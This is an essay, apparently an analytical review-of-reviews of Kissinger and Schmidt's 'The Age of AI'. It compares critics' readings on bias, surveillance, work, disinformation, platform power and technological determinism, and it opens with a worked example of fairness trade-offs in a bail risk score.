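Suppose a court scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and that 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second would be rearrested if released. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who would be rearrested, and 60% of its flags are correct. The score treats the groups equally on these two measures, but not on false flags. In the first group, it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who would not be rearrested, or 40%. In the second, it wrongly flags 80 of 800, or 10%. Better prediction would reduce the errors, but as long as the score is imperfect, someone has to decide which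 kind of fairness matters more, and that decision is as much political and moral as technical.

Elsewhere in the PBS interview, Schmidt called Chinese surveillance a violation of human rights and said it was "not okay for American firms to have helped there". He also told Hoover that AI wasn't yet good enough to make "life critical" decisions, and that a human should make them with its advice, giving pilots and doctors as examples. The same principle would apply to a judge setting bail, but a judge who routinely follows a biased score offers little protection against the bias.

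In the other interview, GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, Schmidt said much more about social media. He blamed its algorithms for political polarisation and for a cycle of addiction that he thought would lead to depression, and he worried most about young people. He admitted he had been "very naïve" about this ten years earlier. He said documents leaked from Facebook made it "pretty clear that management knew what was going on". He also said that Google, under his leadership, had handled similar but simpler problems well.

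When the interviewer, Ian Bremmer, asked Schmidt which social scientists he respected on these issues, Schmidt named nobody. He said that a handful of people had written clearly, but that there were "no organized groups" and no organised meetings. His subject was how humans will live alongside machine intelligence, which is broader than bias. But researchers on fairness and accountability had held their own conference since 2018 and were already studying how people live with AI.

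In February 2023 all three authors responded to the arrival of ChatGPT with *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, in The Wall Street Journal. They returned to the book's main theme, comparing AI with the printing press and warning of a gap between human knowledge and human understanding. The Hannah Arendt Center (2023) quotes their view that the essential difference between the Enlightenment and the age of AI is "not technological but cognitive". They also recommended, in a point MIT News highlighted, that society set limits for responsible use that vary with the technology and "the context of deployment". Under that principle, regulators could hold a hiring system to stricter rules than a chess program. That year Kissinger told an interviewer, in remarks reported by Fortune (2023), that he was trying to do for AI "what I did with respect to nuclear weapons".

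Kissinger died that November. *Genesis*, which he had written with Schmidt and the technology consultant Craig Mundie, came out in 2024. They warn that countries could use AI to attack each other's digital infrastructure. They also fear that people who can't follow a machine's reasoning might return to "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", according to Publishers Weekly. This closely resembles Rotenberg's complaint about an "AI priesthood" whose predictions people were supposed to accept without question. On work and inequality, though, the book looks far into the future. Kirkus Reviews describes a long section on how people might live once AI has removed the need to work, and is puzzled by the authors' conviction that AI's builders expect it to eliminate poverty and inequality.

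Schmidt continued to write about security in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from racing to build superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. That August, in a New York Times essay, he and Selina Xu worried that Silicon Valley was so fixed on building human-level AI that it was alienating the public and missing chances to put existing technology to good use.

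## What the book says and how other reviewers read it

Kissinger and Schmidt's later remarks show what they thought about present harms, but the criticism concerns the book itself. The comparison here relies on reviewers' extensive quotations from the book, not on the full text. The best evidence for a gap in the book's coverage is that several reviewers with different interests noticed it.

The authors also summarised the book in *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a Wall Street Journal essay from the month it came out. They open with the subjects their critics care about, calling concerns about AI "well-known and well-founded" and listing privacy, transparency and biased outcomes in medicine, law enforcement, hiring and loans. The next paragraph begins, "But AI will compel even more fundamental change", and they never return to policing, hiring or loans. Instead they ask, among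 other things, whether an AI that writes the year's best screenplay should win the Oscar. They acknowledged these harms but treated them as familiar background to a bigger subject, which is what the charge of minimisation describes.

### Surveillance, work and disinformation

Kevin Roose's New York Times review includes an AI-written sentence that seems to defend the book on surveillance, praising its authors as "clear-eyed" about how AI could help dictators monitor their citizens. Picciano (2021), in *New Book*, reproduces the review in full. Roose had pasted his opening paragraphs into Sudowrite, a writing program that runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and printed the output after a few failed attempts. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 before the book came out, and Roose's paragraphs contained almost nothing about its contents, so the sentence is a guess at what such a book would cover. In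 his comments on the output, Roose agreed that GPT-3 was right about the book's broad scope, but he didn't mention dictators.

People who had read the book found less on surveillance than GPT-3 had guessed. The Economist's review, *Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt take on AI* (2021), criticised the book for never discussing the camps in which China, with the help of technology, had imprisoned many Uyghurs. Joshua Huminski, who works on national security at a Washington research centre, wrote in Diplomatic Courier's *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there was "next to nothing" on the Uyghurs, China's social credit system or surveillance in Hong Kong. Whittaker and Suchman had noted that the book leaves out the US border wall and the tracking of protesters. Three reviews from quite different political positions therefore found major cases of government surveillance missing, which makes this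 the book's clearest omission.

The missing Chinese cases don't fit Whittaker and Suchman's explanation well, though. They think the authors' agenda depends on fear of China, and the camps would have been an obvious example for stoking that fear. The NSCAI, under Schmidt, had condemned China's use of AI for repression eight months before the book came out. Huminski suspects the authors left these cases out because of "commercial considerations". Kissinger's fifty years of dealings with China's leaders might be another reason. These are guesses, but caution about offending China would explain the omission better than hostility towards China would.

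*The Age of AI* does mention work, but briefly. Huminski thought it barely covered the economic pain of automation, which he expected to reach lawyers, doctors and bankers as well as low-skilled workers. The publisher, Hachette, later gave the subject more prominence than the book had. Its description of the paperback opens with AI-generated falsehoods and professionals "in fear of their jobs", whereas the original blurb opened with AI's successes.

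Whittaker and Suchman had a different complaint about work, that the authors ignore how companies use software to control their workers. Roose, in a paragraph he did write, seems to contradict them. He credits the authors with seeing that the AI people use every day is a much bigger near-term danger than killer robots, and his examples range from social media feed rankings to Uber's and Lyft's dispatch systems. Dispatch is part of how Uber manages its drivers. But the sentence he quotes from the book is about how "we are integrating nonhuman intelligence into the basic fabric of human activity" and doesn't mention Uber, so the example may be his own.

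In *Our AI Odyssey*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) quotes a related passage, in which AI helps "us" decide where to go and how to get there. The passage describes a ride from the passenger's point of view. The authors worry that such passengers will come to depend on AI without noticing. Drivers can hardly fail to notice that they depend on it, and they have other worries, such as their pay and whether the app will cut them off. Roose can be right that the authors saw a danger in everyday systems even if Whittaker and Suchman are right that the authors never mention what those systems do to workers.

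The book gives disinformation much more attention. In Issues in Science and Technology, Rotenberg credits the authors with warning that AI will amplify it. He also thinks they are wise to deny AI speech the protection that human speech has in democratic debate, although he would prefer a law that helps people tell bots from humans. Wink's notes record a passage on fake accounts that use GPT-3 to spread hate speech on a scale that perhaps only another AI could fight (p. 114). They also record a passage on deepfakes as a strategic weapon. Nye typed a few words into GPT-3 and in less than a minute had a plausible false news story about himself.

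Most of this was a forecast in 2021. But according to Nye, the book also describes a harm that had already begun: platforms filter information so that different groups see different versions of reality and grow further apart. Huminski still thought the book "largely glossed over" disinformation, and he doubted that companies would act against it if that cost them market share. He agrees that the book raises the subject, so his complaint is about depth.

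### The power of network platforms

*The Age of AI* does cover network platforms, in a long chapter of their own. Reviewers disagree about how good the chapter is. In *A robot didn't write this review*, published in India's Business Standard, the civil servant Srivatsa Krishna (2021) called it "remarkable". The Economist found it by turns banal, too abstract and "mealy-mouthed", as if the authors were wary of offending any business or government.

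In a later essay that draws on the book, Schmidt (2022) wrote that network platforms "provide value to their users by aggregating them in large numbers". The Age of AI also raises the question of how such large services get on with governments. One difficulty, according to Wink's notes, is that the United States and China are both considering antitrust action while wanting their own companies to lead the world (p. 122).

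Schmidt describes users as receiving value, but they also supply it, because companies use their data to improve AI systems and sell targeted advertising. Krishna, who otherwise admired the book, wrote that it doesn't discuss in any detail the risk that companies will use this data to exploit the people it came from, or how to reduce that risk. In The American Prospect, Whittaker and Suchman criticize the book more harshly for passing over the companies' monopoly on data and infrastructure while describing their services as a "civilizational event". Huminski asks what happens when companies rush products to market and leave ethics for later.

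These reviewers have little else in common, but all of them wanted more about how the platforms' business interests affect the people who use them. The Age of AI concentrates instead on the platforms' power in relation to states. Schmidt was better placed than almost anyone to explain the business side, as he showed a few weeks later when he told the Council on Foreign Relations why a company that wants revenue ends up promoting outrage.

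The authors come closest to this in their Wall Street Journal essay, where they cite the whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegation that Facebook knew its filtering made misinformation and mental illness worse. They don't criticize her, so Whittaker and Suchman are probably wrong to suggest that the authors regard technology whistleblowers in general as "leakers and saboteurs".

### Is AI inevitable?

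Whittaker, Suchman and Rotenberg find technological determinism throughout the book. Roose, who did not much like it, commends the authors for avoiding "A.I. fatalism". Both sides can support their reading with quotations from the book. The passages in the left column of the table come from the three critics, and those on the right come from Roose, Wink and a review by the political scientist John Sutherlin in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly (2023).

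| Passages that suggest AI is inevitable | Passages that suggest people have a choice |
|---|---|
| AI will "undeniably, inevitably" change people and their surroundings | "humans still control" AI |
| Trying to halt AI will "merely cede the future" to people "courageous enough" to continue | People can "shape it with our values" |
| AI's reach "may prove all but inescapable" | "Created by humans, AI should be overseen by humans" |
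| Not using an AI that outperforms people may seem "perverse or even negligent" | Governments, universities and companies "should aim to establish limits" |

The book's conclusion combines the two ideas in a line that The Economist quotes: "While the advancement of AI may be inevitable, its ultimate destination is not." In the newspaper essay, the authors wrote more definitely that the advance "is inevitable".

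Roose and the critics are looking for different beliefs in the book. Roose uses "fatalism" to mean the belief that people are powerless to change the course of AI, which the authors clearly don't hold. The critics use "determinism" for a view that begins with the claim that AI will keep advancing whatever anyone does, and the authors accept that claim or come very close to it. Sutherlin noticed both sides of the book. He quotes the call for limits, asks how anyone would set them, and concludes that in the authors' view "the AI Rubicon has been crossed".

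A single sentence can support both readings. Rotenberg quotes the authors' statement that societies must understand the changes AI brings so that they can "reconcile them with their values, structures, and social contracts", and he takes it to mean that people should adapt to the machines. But a society can also reconcile a change with its values by altering the change, and a reader who remembers the phrase "shape it with our values" will probably read the sentence that way.

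Rotenberg also makes the sentence about negligence look stronger than it is by leaving out a qualification that The Nation prints, "at least as an adjunct to human efforts". With those words restored, the authors predict that people will blame a professional for not consulting a better AI, not that the professional must obey it. The prediction isn't far-fetched. Nye notes that AI can read mammograms more reliably than human technicians, and wonders whether patients will sue doctors who overrule it.

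The critics have a better case on whether people may refuse to use AI at all. The Age of AI argues against halting AI mainly because rivals would continue developing it. As The Economist summarises the argument, nobody can uninvent the technology, so the United States should develop and shape its military uses instead of leaving that to countries with other values. This is a serious argument about weapons, but it has little force against a city that forbids its police to use facial recognition, because no rival country gains much from the ban.

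The passages that reviewers quote don't draw this distinction. In the newspaper essay, the authors recommend a middle course between the "extreme reactions" of "either deferring to AI or resisting it". Rotenberg reports that in the book they liken people who reject AI to the Amish and the Mennonites. But such communities reject a technology for themselves, whereas the campaigners whom Whittaker and Suchman admire want laws that bind companies and the police. A law against one use of AI is a normal way for a democracy to shape it.

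Even so, *The Age of AI* favours arms control for AI and restrictions on its use in developing biological weapons. If governments can agree not to build a weapon, a single government can decide, without a treaty, not to use a bail algorithm. So the authors aren't strict determinists, but they seem much readier to consider refusing AI in war than in hiring or policing.

### Reviewers with other priorities

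Publishers Weekly reviewed the book in June 2021, more than four months before it came out. Its reviewer found the authors' remarks on how AI affects daily life "cursory" but their questions about geopolitics thought-provoking. The review is probably the best independent support for the view that the authors were focused on something other than AI's present harms, since it did not come from an AI ethics critic.

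Roose also used the word "cursory", but applied it more widely. He made fun of the book's conclusion that nations must make "urgent decisions" about human dignity, and pointed out that it doesn't explain how to restrict AI in biological weapons or who might stand in the way. The Economist and Krishna both noted that the book calls for a partnership between people and machines without explaining how to achieve it. If the book is vague about nearly everything, its vagueness about present harms needs no special explanation.

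The Age of AI is vaguer about some subjects than others. The Economist found its discussion of international security, Kissinger's field, the most substantial, and singled out the chapter on platforms as a weakness. Inexperience can't explain that weakness, since a former head of Google co-wrote the book.

The Economist liked the book despite these faults and called it "a salutary warning". Nye's review for Project Syndicate was warmer still. He called the book "wonderfully readable", though he wished the authors had offered more solutions. His long summary covers elections, medicine, chess, China and arms control, but not discrimination, policing or the treatment of workers. Nye spent his career on international relations and wrote about what interested him, but he read the book closely and sympathetically, and he would probably have mentioned those harms if the authors had given them much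 prominence.

Quillette's *The Case Against the Case Against AI* makes the opposite complaint, that the book is too alarmed. The reviewer read it as warning of an apocalypse that only treaties could prevent, when machine-learning systems were just sophisticated counting machines. The reviewer compared these systems, whose predictions assume that the future will resemble the past, to a turkey that expects its daily meal on the morning the farmer kills it. The review concluded that the systems could be dangerously wrong in rare situations and that nobody should rely on them to decide when to fire a weapon. It also predicted that they would never conceive new science, which now looks wrong.

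Quillette's reviewer is surprisingly close to Whittaker and Suchman on two points. All three think The Age of AI makes AI sound mystical. The Quillette review also opens by describing how platforms extract people's data and sell their profiles, and it puts Google's advertising revenue for one quarter of 2021 at $53 billion. The reviewer then sets the ethics of this aside to discuss what machines can know, and later mentions in passing that the reviewer's own company uses similar methods to adjudicate claims. An AI ethics critic would have wanted more detail about the people whose claims the company turned down.
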